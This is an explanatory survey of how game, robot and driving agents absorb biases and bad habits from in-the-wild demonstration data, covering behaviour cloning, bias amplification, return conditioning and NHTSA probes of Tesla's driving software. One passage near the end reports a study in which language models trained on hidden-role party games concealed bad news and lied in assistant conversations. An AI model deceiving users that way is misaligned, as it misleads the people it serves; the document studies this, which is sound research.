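# Biases and Harmful Behaviour That General-Purpose Agents Learn from In-the-Wild Datasets

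## How agents learn from recorded behaviour, and how unwanted behaviour gets in

A general-purpose agent is a single trained system that carries out many tasks by choosing actions one after another in response to what it observes. The actions may be button presses in a video game, movements of a robot arm, or commands that a language model sends to other software. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in current systems it is usually a large neural network.

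Developers train such policies instead of writing them by hand. The training data are mostly demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing a task that include what the person saw and, where available, what the person did. Good demonstrations are expensive, so developers increasingly use in-the-wild datasets, meaning material from ordinary life or the internet that nobody produced under controlled conditions for training. This material contains a great deal of skill, but also carelessness, prejudice and coincidence, and a training procedure that scores a policy by its resemblance to the data does not by itself separate these from the skill.

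Showing that a dataset contains harmful content does not show that a model has absorbed it, or that an agent will act on it. A count of offensive captions is evidence about the dataset, and a test of which words a model links with which faces is evidence about the model. Neither establishes what a robot will do when it has to choose between two people.

### Three ways to build an agent

The most direct method is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each situation. The standard early example is Gato, the DeepMind system that Reed, Żołna and colleagues presented in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). They converted text, image patches, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of numbered units called tokens, and trained a network of 1.2 billion parameters to predict the text and actions in it. One set of weights covered 604 tasks. To run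 Gato, they gave it an observation, carried out the action it produced, gave it the new observation, and repeated. Most of its action recordings came from programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) rather than from people. Internet video usually lacks a record of the actions, but a second model can infer them. The Minecraft agent VPT learned from online footage this way, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues recount in *Physical AI* (2026).

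A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a newer kind of robot policy. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on paired images and text, mostly from the web, and train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, date the approach to RT-2 in 2023 and trace how quickly its data has grown and come to include less controlled sources. OpenVLA used 970,000 recorded episodes, and π0 used about 10,000 hours of robot operation. SmolVLA used 22,900 episodes uploaded by hobbyists and other community members, and a recent version of NVIDIA's GR00T added 20,000 hours of first-person video from cameras worn by people.

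A developer can also skip the robot data by taking a finished language model, describing some tools to it, and letting it act by writing calls to them. Most software agents work like this, and the approach has recently begun to work for robots. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, with no robot fine-tuning, a tool for moving a simulated robot's grippers to positions it named, while ordinary geometry software calculated the joint angles. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials, against 19.34% for the best of 40 public robot policies, although the language models also received a written description of each task that the public policies had not had. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% with the same tool. Bad movements are harder to trace to their source in this arrangement, because there is no set of robot demonstrations to inspect, only the model's general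 training.

### What a perfect imitator does

Behaviour cloning has a short mathematical statement. Write $h$ for the situation (everything the agent has observed so far, including the task), $a$ for the action the demonstrator took, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\big],$$

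which is the same as maximising the average log-probability of what the demonstrators did. Gato's loss is this formula applied token by token, and Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give a version of it as the objective for most VLAs. Whether the cup broke appears nowhere in it.

To find the ideal solution, fix one situation and let $p(a \mid h)$ be the share of recorded cases in which each action followed. The expected loss there splits into two parts:

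$$-\sum_a p(a \mid h)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the recorded shares. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, then, the best policy reproduces the frequencies in the data. If several people made the recordings, those frequencies are a mixture,

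$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \sum_i w_i(h)\, p_i(a \mid h),$$

where $p_i$ is the behaviour of demonstrator $i$ and $w_i(h)$ is the share of recorded encounters with that situation that came from demonstrator $i$. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, derive the result for equal weights; *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) uses the weighted form. The equal-weights result has a deflating corollary: a policy that samples from the mixture never outperforms the best of its demonstrators, because its expected score is an average of theirs.

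Take a warehouse where 70% of the recorded attempts come from hurried operators, who drop the object in 20% of attempts, and 30% from careful ones, who drop it in 2%. A faithful imitator drops it in

$$0.70 \times 0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.02 = 0.146,$$

or 14.6% of attempts. Out of every thousand attempts that is 146 drops, and 140 of them trace back to the hurried operators. The average survives even if the network can tell the two groups apart from their opening movements. It will then behave like a hurried operator in some attempts and a careful one in others, in the recorded proportions.

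Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe standard methods as "absorbing the weaknesses of any suboptimal demonstrators". One remedy is to estimate each demonstrator's expertise, but this is harder when the recordings are unlabelled. In a simulated walking task, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) finds that when all the demonstrators are poor, these estimates get worse with fewer demonstrators.

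Real policies fall short of the ideal, sometimes harmfully. Some developers train with a squared-error loss, which pushes the policy towards the average action instead of the mixture. If half the demonstrators grasp a cup by the handle and half by the rim, the average is a grasp in between, which nobody demonstrated and which may fail. Gao and colleagues cite an insertion task with a one-millimetre tolerance, where a squared-error policy succeeded 6.7% of the time and a method that can represent several distinct actions succeeded 83.3% of the time.

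### When a policy exaggerates its data

The mixture result assumes that the policy samples its actions at random in the proportions it has learned. Gato does this, but developers often have a policy take the most likely action, or something close to it. Suppose that in some situation 60% of demonstrators choose action A and 40% choose B. A policy that samples will choose A 60% of the time, while one that always takes the most likely action will never choose B, even though it has learned the proportions correctly.

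Intermediate settings usually use a temperature, $\tau$. Each probability is raised to the power $1/\tau$, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. At a temperature of 1, A keeps its 60%. Its probability rises to 69% at 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 98% at 0.1.

Always taking the likeliest action can help or hurt, depending on what the majority was doing. In the warehouse, suppose each drop happens because an operator accidentally opens the gripper at the wrong moment. These slips are in the minority in every situation, so a policy that always takes the likeliest action would avoid them. But suppose the drops come from a fast, loose grip that the hurried operators always use. Then 70% of the recorded grips are loose, so the policy uses a loose grip every time and drops the object in 20% of attempts, more often than the faithful imitator does.

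Chess experiments provide evidence for the benign case. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1,000 and another only on games between players rated up to 1,300. At a temperature of 0.001, both models played at around 1,500. The low temperature acted as a majority vote, which can remove blunders most players would not have made but cannot remove mistakes most of them share. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outperform the players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data.

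The classic measurement of the harmful case comes from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a model that labels who is doing what in a photograph. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking images in its training set, but in only 16% of the trained model's predictions. As a simple version of the mechanism, they point out that a classifier trained only for accuracy on lopsided data can learn to give the majority label every time. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) finds that this amplification tends to grow with the bias in the data, that very small and very large training sets seem to produce less of it, and that it can shift a great deal during training.

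These results are for classifiers, so they show that trained models can exaggerate biases in their data, but not how much any given agent does. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that amplification is the difference between a model's bias and its data's bias, so a model can score zero while exactly copying an unfair disparity.

### Four routes for harm

An agent can behave in unwanted ways because it copies bad conduct, learns accidental patterns, meets situations missing from its data, or inherits social associations from pretraining. These causes call for different repairs.

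The warehouse case is an example of copied conduct. The policy learned behaviour that the demonstrators actually showed, so it succeeded by the standard of its training objective. Better optimisation or a larger network will only make the copy more exact. Changing the data helps, as does giving the policy labels that mark which recordings were good.

Agents can learn accidental patterns even from recordings in which nobody behaved badly. Suppose every recording of a robot opening a drawer comes from a laboratory with a blue table. The table's colour then predicts the right action as well as the drawer does, and the training objective does not favour relying on the drawer. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Kadam and Parsa note that policies trained on long histories of observations can also learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action, and that this is one reason most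 VLAs use only the current observation. Reed and colleagues describe a related problem in Gato. When several tasks look alike, the model's own sampled actions can lead it to solve the wrong one, so they began each run with a recording of the desired task.

When situations are missing from the demonstrations, an agent's errors can build up. Its actions determine what it sees next, so a small error, such as a slightly crooked grasp, can lead to a view that appears in no demonstration. The policy hasn't learned what to do there, so its next action is likely to be worse. If a policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving the situations it was trained on, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred steps. This is why, as Gao and colleagues stress, a low error in predicting recorded actions does not guarantee success at the task. It is also a reason for caution when cleaning up data,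 because flawless demonstrations don't show how to recover from mistakes. The developers of π0 pretrained it on varied data partly to teach recovery, then used curated recordings to teach precision.

Social biases can enter a model before it trains on any robot data. Li and colleagues point out that pretraining on web-scale collections exposes a model to their biases, misinformation and harmful content, and that developers usually freeze the part of a vision-language-action model (VLA) that processes images or adjust it only lightly afterwards. Training on a few thousand hours of laundry folding does little to change what the model associates with a face. A robot can therefore treat people unequally even when its demonstrators were scrupulous, and later experiments with the vision-language model CLIP gave a concrete example.

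Developers now often supplement imitation with reinforcement learning, which reduces some of these problems. It scores outcomes, so it can penalise a dropped object directly. Kadam and Parsa report that one such method, RECAP, roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks, which included laundry folding and espresso making. But reinforcement learning corrects only what the reward measures. A program can compute an object's distance from its target, though it has more difficulty measuring cleanliness, an example from Gao and colleagues. And a reward for well-folded shirts does not depend on whose shirts the robot folds first.

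### Two meanings of "bias"

"Bias" covers two faults here. Social bias means treating people differently without justification based on race, gender, disability or a similar trait. Dataset bias is a systematic gap between what a dataset contains and the situations an agent will meet. The drawer recordings with the blue table have plenty of dataset bias but no social bias.

A dataset can also represent the world accurately and still teach an agent harmful behaviour, which is the more troublesome case. For example, a set of photographs might record exactly who cooks in a country where women do most of the cooking. A household robot trained on it might bring the cooking utensils to the woman in the room when a man asked for them. Collecting more representative data, the standard remedy for dataset bias, would not fix this, because the problem lies in the world that the data accurately represents.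 Unrepresentative data and harmful behaviour can also occur together. A system trained on a face dataset with few dark-skinned people may serve those people worse.

### What the builders of Gato and RoboCat expected

Reed and colleagues, who built Gato, one of the first generalist agents, anticipated some of these problems. In their broader impact statement, they wrote that because Gato can act as a vision-language model, it "inherits similar concerns" to those raised in earlier work on such models. They added a concern specific to agents, that behaviour learned in one domain, such as fighting moves from arcade games, might surface in another. They judged the tools for mitigating such harms underdeveloped and did not release Gato to users.

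A year later, in *RoboCat*, Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) described a robot-arm agent built on Gato's design. They wrote that it "inherits many of the safety concerns discussed in Gato" and that transferring skills between robot bodies could produce undesired movements.

Both statements predict that because one system resembles another, it probably shares its faults. That reasoning is sensible but loose. Gato took about 15% of its training mix from text and images, much of it from the web, so it could have learned social associations. Its action recordings came mostly from high-scoring programs, so they contained little human misconduct to copy. RoboCat borrowed Gato's architecture, but it took its instructions as pictures of the finished task instead of text, and it learned partly from people steering robot arms by hand. Concerns about copied habits therefore apply more strongly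 to RoboCat than to Gato, while concerns about language apply to it only weakly. Bousmalis and colleagues also had fine-tuned versions of RoboCat collect new recordings for training its successor, so a clumsy habit picked up from a human operator could be passed on through that data.

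## Game-playing agents trained on internet video

Gato learned its actions mostly from other programs, which leaves open what an agent picks up from people. Since 2022, developers have trained agents on tens of thousands of hours of online video of people playing games. Games are convenient for studying copied behaviour because mistakes do little harm and software can count much of what an agent does. The drawback is that attacking strangers or taking their belongings, which would be wrong elsewhere, is often correct play.

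### How VPT got actions out of Minecraft video

A screen recording shows what happened in a game but not which keys the player pressed, which behaviour cloning needs to know. In 2022, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI described a way round this problem in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Their agent played Minecraft, an open-ended game of gathering, building and survival, with the same mouse and keyboard controls as people, at 20 actions per second.

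OpenAI began by hiring contractors to play while software logged every key press and mouse movement. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action the player took at each moment from the video frames before and after it. If an inventory window opens in the next frame, the player almost certainly just pressed the inventory key. A policy has to choose that key press before the window opens, which, as OpenAI's announcement explains, means inferring what the player wants to do and how to do it. The inverse dynamics model's task is much easier, so it needed roughly a hundredth of the data. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on held-out recordings, and later experiments suggested that 100 hours of contractor play would have been nearly as good.

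Baker and colleagues then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They used a classifier trained on 8,800 labelled images to discard segments that showed logos or a streamer's face, or that came from other versions or modes of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The classifier did not filter segments by how people played.

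Finally, the inverse model labelled the remaining video and a network of half a billion parameters learned from it by behaviour cloning. With $o_t$ for the frame at time $t$ and $T$ for the length of the video, the training objective was

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(\hat a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad \hat a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T).$$

The policy predicts actions using only the past, while the inverse model uses the whole clip. The policy learns from the inferred key presses, $\hat a_t$, rather than the web players' real ones, so if the inverse model repeatedly makes the same mistake, the policy will learn it as though people had done it.

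### What the Minecraft agent did unasked

Baker and colleagues ran the trained agent in Minecraft for 2,500 one-hour sessions with no goal or reward. It chopped down trees, made planks, swam, and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block beneath itself, a common trick among human players. It also killed zombies, hunted wild animals, and took rare items from village chests.

Hunting and taking from chests are ordinary Minecraft play, so the agent did nothing wrong. But nobody had asked it to do either, and it would have learned to cheat or harass just as readily from the same training objective if the videos had contained enough of that behaviour. VPT therefore shows an agent learning habits from recorded play and acting on them, although these habits were harmless. Baker and colleagues do not compare how often the agent did these things with how often they occur in the videos, so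 their results do not show whether it exaggerated them.

Baker and colleagues counted crafting tables, the workbenches that players need before they can make most tools. The agent made 0.19 per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. Lack of skill explains some of the gap, since making a table takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. Differences between the web players and the contractors may explain some too. After seven passes through the web data, the agent started to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions, even as its predictions of web players kept improving. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have played differently or that their screens looked different. Much of the web footage presumably also shows players who had built their tables long before.

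For a much smaller dataset, contractors spent ten minutes at a time in new worlds building a simple house. After fine-tuning on these recordings, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began making wooden and stone tools. Fine-tuning on web videos of players starting new worlds gave only 2.5 times as many tables and no new behaviours.

The 213-fold gain was a success, as it is usually described, but the agent may be making far more tables than a player needs. If the multiple applies to the same hourly baseline, the agent makes about 40 an hour, over seven times the contractors' rate in ordinary play. The most likely explanation is that every house-building recording covers the opening minutes of a game, when making a table is the right thing to do, so an agent trained on them may keep playing the opening for the whole hour.

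The demonstrations chosen to teach house-building also increased other behaviours, which their designers had not requested. Baker and colleagues saw the agent raid villages and hunt animals more often after fine-tuning. They don't explain why, but the contractors may simply have done both while gathering materials.

Baker and colleagues expected no direct harm from their Minecraft models. However, they warned that as the method spread to other domains, developers would need to assess and reduce the known harms of training on internet data, "such as emulating inappropriate behavior".

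### NitroGen and the controller on the screen

VPT's inverse model covered a single game. For *NitroGen*, an NVIDIA-led team (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) found footage that already shows the player's actions. Some players broadcast with a small picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, were the main early users of these displays, and other players of action games later adopted them.

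The team's software compared each video with about 300 controller templates to locate the gamepad, and a network then read the buttons and joysticks. On recordings with known inputs, the network read 96% of button states correctly. The joystick readings were less exact, with an $R^2$ of 0.84 (1 would be perfect agreement).

The raw collection held 71,000 hours in 38,739 videos by 818 creators, an average of about 87 hours per creator. The finished dataset has 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games, but fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and together supply more than a third of the total. Action role-playing games account for 34.9% of the hours and platform games for 18.4%.

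Magne and colleagues corrected two faults that arose from ordinary features of recorded play. The first was that a model trained on all 71,000 hours of footage predicted doing nothing too often. People playing games spend a lot of time pressing nothing, and the model learned from that footage. One likely reason the problem was so marked is that when the agent stands still, the screen hardly changes, so its next prediction will probably be to stand still again. The team kept only segments in which the player was pressing a button or moving a joystick at least half the time, which left 55% of the footage.

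That filter measures activity, which is a rough stand-in for skill. It will have removed players who had left the room, but also players who were watching an enemy before choosing when to strike. The loss hardly matters in a game, but the same filter would be riskier for a robot working near people, because the robot sometimes needs to wait. Filters for robot data usually look for other signs of quality.

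For the second repair, Magne and colleagues masked the picture of the gamepad in every video. Otherwise, a model could predict the player's button presses by reading the lit buttons and ignoring the game. Such a model would do very well in training but fail in a real game, where nobody's inputs appear on the screen. They left in other clutter, including live chat windows, requests to subscribe and progress trackers. A speedrunner's progress tracker could plausibly hint at what comes next, though it reveals far less than the gamepad did.

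To measure what the agent had learned in general, the team left one game out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the agent on a limited amount of footage from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on that footage. Pretraining raised task completion by an average of 10% on a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle, and by 25% on a three-dimensional action role-playing game. These gains are relative, so 50 successes compared with the other network's 40 would be a 25% gain.

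With 30 hours of footage from the action role-playing game, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. Magne and colleagues think the results differed between the two games because three-dimensional action role-playing games are more common in the training data than games like the roguelike. This explanation fits the results, but two games are too few to establish it, and the breakdown by task type comes from only one of them.

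The paper reports that its dataset leans towards action games and games played with a gamepad, and that the agent may therefore do worse at strategy and simulation games, which need more planning and keyboard input. It doesn't discuss how the 818 video creators played. Speedrunners, for example, often skip dialogue and exploit programming errors, and an agent trained on enough of their videos might do the same.

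### Asking for a high score

Both VPT and NitroGen improve on their raw data by removing some of it. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) instead kept both good and bad play in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. During training, they gave the network a label for how well each stretch of play had turned out, and when running it, they set that label to a good outcome. This is usually called return conditioning, where the return is the total score still to come.

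Their data came from programs, not people. A reinforcement-learning system called DQN had left recordings from every stage of its training on 41 Atari games, 4.1 billion steps in all, ranging from clumsy beginnings to expert play. The network learned to predict the return $R$ that would follow from a situation $h$, and then the action $a$ that went with that return. Plain behaviour cloning, which reproduces the mixture of behaviour in its data, amounts to averaging over every return:

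$$\pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,P(a \mid h, R).$$

Lee and colleagues left the second factor alone and used Bayes' rule to reweight the first:

$$P(R \mid h, \text{expert}) \;\propto\; P(R \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right).$$

They set $\kappa$ to 10, which multiplies the weight of the best possible return by about 22,000 relative to the worst. The factor $P(R \mid h)$ keeps the requested return realistic, because a perfect score that almost never follows from the present situation stays improbable even after reweighting. At each step the agent samples a return from the new distribution and then an action that fits it.

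The return-conditioned agent outscored behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games. Lee and colleagues also trained both kinds of agent on only the best 10% of the recordings. Cloning improved because it no longer had bad examples to copy. The return-conditioned agent got worse, since it had been using those examples to learn what poor play leads to. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so small differences between games may be noise. The general pattern is easier to trust because it matches the mathematical prediction.

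In their remarks on social impact, they suggest that an agent that acts on reward feedback may be "easier to align with human values and goals" than one that only imitates. One could test this in the warehouse from the previous section, where a plain imitator dropped 14.6% of objects.

Suppose the score is 1 for an intact delivery and 0 for a drop, and the agent asks for a 1. Hurried operators, with their loose grip, deliver intact 80% of the time against 98% for careful ones, so a request for success does little to exclude them. By Bayes' rule the loose grip's share falls from 70% to

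$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.80}{0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.98} \approx 0.656,$$

and the drop rate falls only to 13.8%. Scoring longer stretches of work would help much more. A hurried operator has about a 1% chance of getting through twenty objects without a drop, against 67% for a careful one, so a request for twenty clean deliveries brings the loose grip's share down to 4% and the drop rate to 2.7%.

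Now suppose the score rewards speed and ignores drops, 60% of hurried attempts and 10% of careful ones are fast, and fast attempts within each group are no more likely to end in a drop than slow ones. Conditioning the agent on a fast delivery then raises the loose grip's share to 93% and the drop rate to 18.8%, so an agent conditioned on a high score does more damage than one that only copies the data.

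So the suggestion holds for harms that the score counts, if it counts them over a long enough period to distinguish good operators from bad ones. Harms that the score leaves out stay in the data, and reweighting will increase them whenever they accompany high scores. Even the Atari scores left out information, because Lee and colleagues reduced every reward to −1, 0 or +1, which made a large gain count the same as a small one.

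Reinforcement learning after imitation has the same limit. When Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT to obtain a diamond pickaxe, they rewarded the items needed along the way and added a penalty for drifting from the imitation policy. Without the penalty, the agent forgot skills before it could use them, and its progress stalled. With the penalty, and with earlier fine-tuning on the videos of new worlds, the agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. The penalty preserves whatever the agent learned from people, including any habit that the reward does not cover.

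### Whether aggression learned in games carries over

An agent that can keep habits nobody rewarded might also use them in settings where they are inappropriate. Reed and colleagues raised this possibility for Gato, with arcade fighting as their example. Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) discussed it more fully in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, which describes an open-source agent inspired by Gato. They wrote that such an agent might carry aggressive actions that are legitimate in a game into the real world, where they would be harmful. They called this a "theoretical risk" and said they knew of no work demonstrating such transfer between domains.

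Gallouédec and colleagues' agent completely failed to learn some simulated robot-arm tasks, including one called basketball. The tasks share the same kinds of observations and actions, and the researchers suspect that the agent could not always tell which one it was facing. If so, the failure is a mild example of how an agent that mistakes one situation for another may do something that would have been right in the other.

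The general claim that game training can affect robots has gained good support since 2024. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games and applications, including the violent games GTA V, Cyberpunk 2077 and Apex Legends. They also built an inverse dynamics model that works across games and used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube footage. Pretraining on 259 hours of human recordings raised a small model's success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects, from 84.8% to 96.6%. On a real robot arm, it raised success at placing a cube in a box from 70% to 80%, though over only 30 attempts.

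Adding the YouTube footage lowered the LIBERO result to 92.2% but raised success in simulated navigation from 75.3% to 83.3%. Choi and colleagues attribute the LIBERO drop to manipulation needing precise human recordings more than a large volume of data.

Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar overall benefit in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*. They gave a robot policy extra training on 223 hours of recordings from 20 games, including shooting and driving games, and its average success rate on LIBERO rose from 85.90% to 90.55%. Some tasks changed much more than the average. Success at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 out of 50 attempts, while success at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. Shan and colleagues point out that the game-trained policy also had more training in total, so the games may not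 explain all of the improvement.

Both experiments measure whether the robot completes its task, and a success rate for moving mugs would not show whether the policy had become more inclined to strike someone. The way Shan and colleagues transferred the training also makes it less likely that attacks would carry over directly. Their policy learned to predict key presses and mouse movements from games, but they switched that output off before the robot stage and never taught the policy to convert game commands, such as firing a gun, into arm movements. The policy still keeps what the network learned about how scenes look and change. That could in principle include a tendency to treat approaching figures as targets, though nobody has reported looking for one.

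Work confined to games gives better evidence that habits, as opposed to skills, can transfer between tasks. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents on one game, tested them on others, and found that training can instil a "default strategy" that suits the first game but is wrong for another. Training on FrozenLake, in which the player picks a safe path across a grid, made agents worse at the tile-sliding puzzle 2048, seemingly because they carried over a habit of caution.

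The closest thing to a test of the hypothesis concerns lying. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on party games such as Werewolves, in which some players must hide their role from the others. The models learned first by imitating winning players' turns, then by reinforcement learning with a reward for winning. The researchers then put the models into ordinary assistant conversations where they had an incentive to hide bad news, for instance about a product.

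Before any game training, the main model told outright falsehoods in 62% of these conversations. This fell to 47% after it was trained to imitate winners, and to 31% after the longest period of reinforcement learning. Partial lies, meaning concealment and evasion, rose from 27% to 45% during the reinforcement learning, while the rate of truthful answers did not change significantly. The same shift had taken place inside the games. When the model played a hidden role, it made fewer statements it knew to be false, but the share of its speeches accusing players it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Accusations are harder to disprove than factual claims, and the model was rewarded only for winning.

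A style of deception learned in games thus appeared in conversations unrelated to games, but more lying in the game did not lead to more lying everywhere. A party game is also similar to an assistant conversation, since both consist of text and reward concealment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a reason to think this similarity matters. Language models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data gave harmful answers more often when a new prompt was closer to the training data in the model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm.

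If robot policies behave similarly, which is a guess, a kitchen is probably too unlike a shooting game for much to carry over. A security robot patrolling a realistic city street would be more worrying. The aggression hypothesis is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by pretraining one policy on combat games and another on equal hours of peaceful games, fine-tuning both on identical robot demonstrations, and measuring how fast and how forcefully each moves when a dummy steps into its path.

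## Bad habits copied from human drivers and robot operators

Agents can learn bad habits directly from human drivers and robot operators, because developers train them on recordings of drivers who speed and operators who knock things over. Whether agents would also carry habits learned in games into the physical world is still a guess. The stakes are higher in driving, but the evidence is better for robots, because researchers have been able to change how the operators behaved and observe the effect on the policy.

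### Driving systems trained on ordinary drivers

In 2023, Tesla demonstrated a new version of its Full Self-Driving software (FSD). InsideEVs reported that the system learned to mimic human drivers from footage that millions of Teslas had recorded on ordinary roads. During a drive through Palo Alto, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said that no line of code instructed the car to stop at a stop sign, slow down for speed bumps or leave room for cyclists.

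If this description is accurate, FSD is behaviour cloning on an in-the-wild dataset, so it will also learn from drivers who break the law unless Tesla removes their clips or adds a penalty for illegal driving. Musk's remarks don't make clear how Tesla chooses its footage, which affects how much illegal driving FSD learns.

Imitation should pass on common bad habits more than rare ones. If 1% of drivers run a particular red light and 70% exceed the limit on a particular road, a policy that copies these drivers faithfully will speed far more often than it runs the light, and a policy that always takes the most likely action will speed every time and never run the light. If a self-driving car often commits a violation that few drivers commit, imitation is a less plausible explanation.

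### The US investigation of traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in about 2.88 million Teslas. The evaluation covers versions that a human driver must supervise at all times. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common reports were of cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Tesla had filed six reports of cars that ran a red light and crashed, and four of those crashes injured someone.

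A violation alone does not show that imitation caused it. The system may have misread the light, and some drivers complained that it failed to detect or display the signal correctly. It may have learned a shortcut, such as starting to move when the car alongside does, or the intersection may have looked unlike anything in the training footage. NHTSA does not mention imitation or training data in the document.

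Two details count somewhat against the idea that the car simply copied human drivers. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the intersection while the light was still red. People occasionally do this, for instance when they mistake another lane's green light for their own, but drivers who run red lights don't usually stop first. Several incidents also took place at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem. Repeated errors in one place suggest that the layout, signals or map caused the system's errors, although a local driving habit could produce the same cluster.

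By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company-filed reports and 4 media reports. That day, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla to assess the causes and provide a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to show how the system classified the traffic signals, whether that classification was correct, and what the system planned to do next.

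Those records could narrow down the possible causes. If a car correctly identified a red light and planned to cross anyway, it did not misread the signal, so the remaining explanations are a copied habit, a shortcut or a planning fault. Telling these apart would require comparing the car's behaviour with what drivers did at similar intersections in the training footage, and NHTSA did not ask for that comparison in any of its eleven requests. It did ask how many miles the cars had driven with FSD engaged, a figure needed to turn the 58 incidents into a rate and compare it with that of human drivers.

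In January 2026, Tesla said that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, and NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for some answers to late February. On 4 March, NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 13 April to describe the changes it had made to the system. CBT News listed the red-light investigation as still active at about that time. By then, NHTSA had moved a separate investigation, into how the same software handles poor visibility, to a more advanced stage called an engineering analysis. In the traffic-violation case, the regulator was still collecting information, and the cause had not been established.

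A newer complaint describes behaviour that looks more like something a car could have learned from people. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes in a fleet of roughly 1,000 vehicles. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the petitioner's evidence consists of three videos from social media, and that NHTSA has until around 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

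The school-zone speeding is so far an allegation about four incidents. Many otherwise careful drivers speed, so imitation is a more plausible explanation for speeding than for running red lights. But school-zone limits often apply only at certain times of day, and a car could also speed because it failed to detect the sign or account for the time.

### How OopsieVerse scores damage

To show that careless demonstrations cause careless behaviour, researchers have to change the demonstrations and keep everything else the same. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) did this for household robots in simulation, where breaking things does no real damage. Most robot simulators record only whether the robot finished its task, so a policy can get a perfect score for putting away a cereal box even if it knocks the bottles off the shelf.

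Their software gives every tracked object a health score, which starts at 100 and can fall to 0. The robot can have one too. At each time step $t$, the software subtracts any new damage:

$$h(t) = h(t-1) - \big[d_{\text{mech}}(t) + d_{\text{therm}}(t) + d_{\text{fluid}}(t)\big].$$

The three terms stand for mechanical, thermal and liquid damage. If an object has several parts, the software scores each part separately and gives the object the score of its worst part. Health never recovers, so a robot cannot make up for an early collision by being gentle later.

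Mechanical damage depends on the forces touching the object. The software splits these into $F_\parallel$, the force along the direction in which the object is accelerating, and $F_\perp$, the rest. A blow or a drop shows up mostly in the first, and squeezing or pressing against a fixed surface mostly in the second. The damage is then

$$d_{\text{mech}}(t) = \Lambda \max\big(\alpha F_\parallel(t) + \beta F_\perp(t) - E,\ 0\big),$$

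where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force, $E$ is the load it can bear unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly it loses health beyond that.

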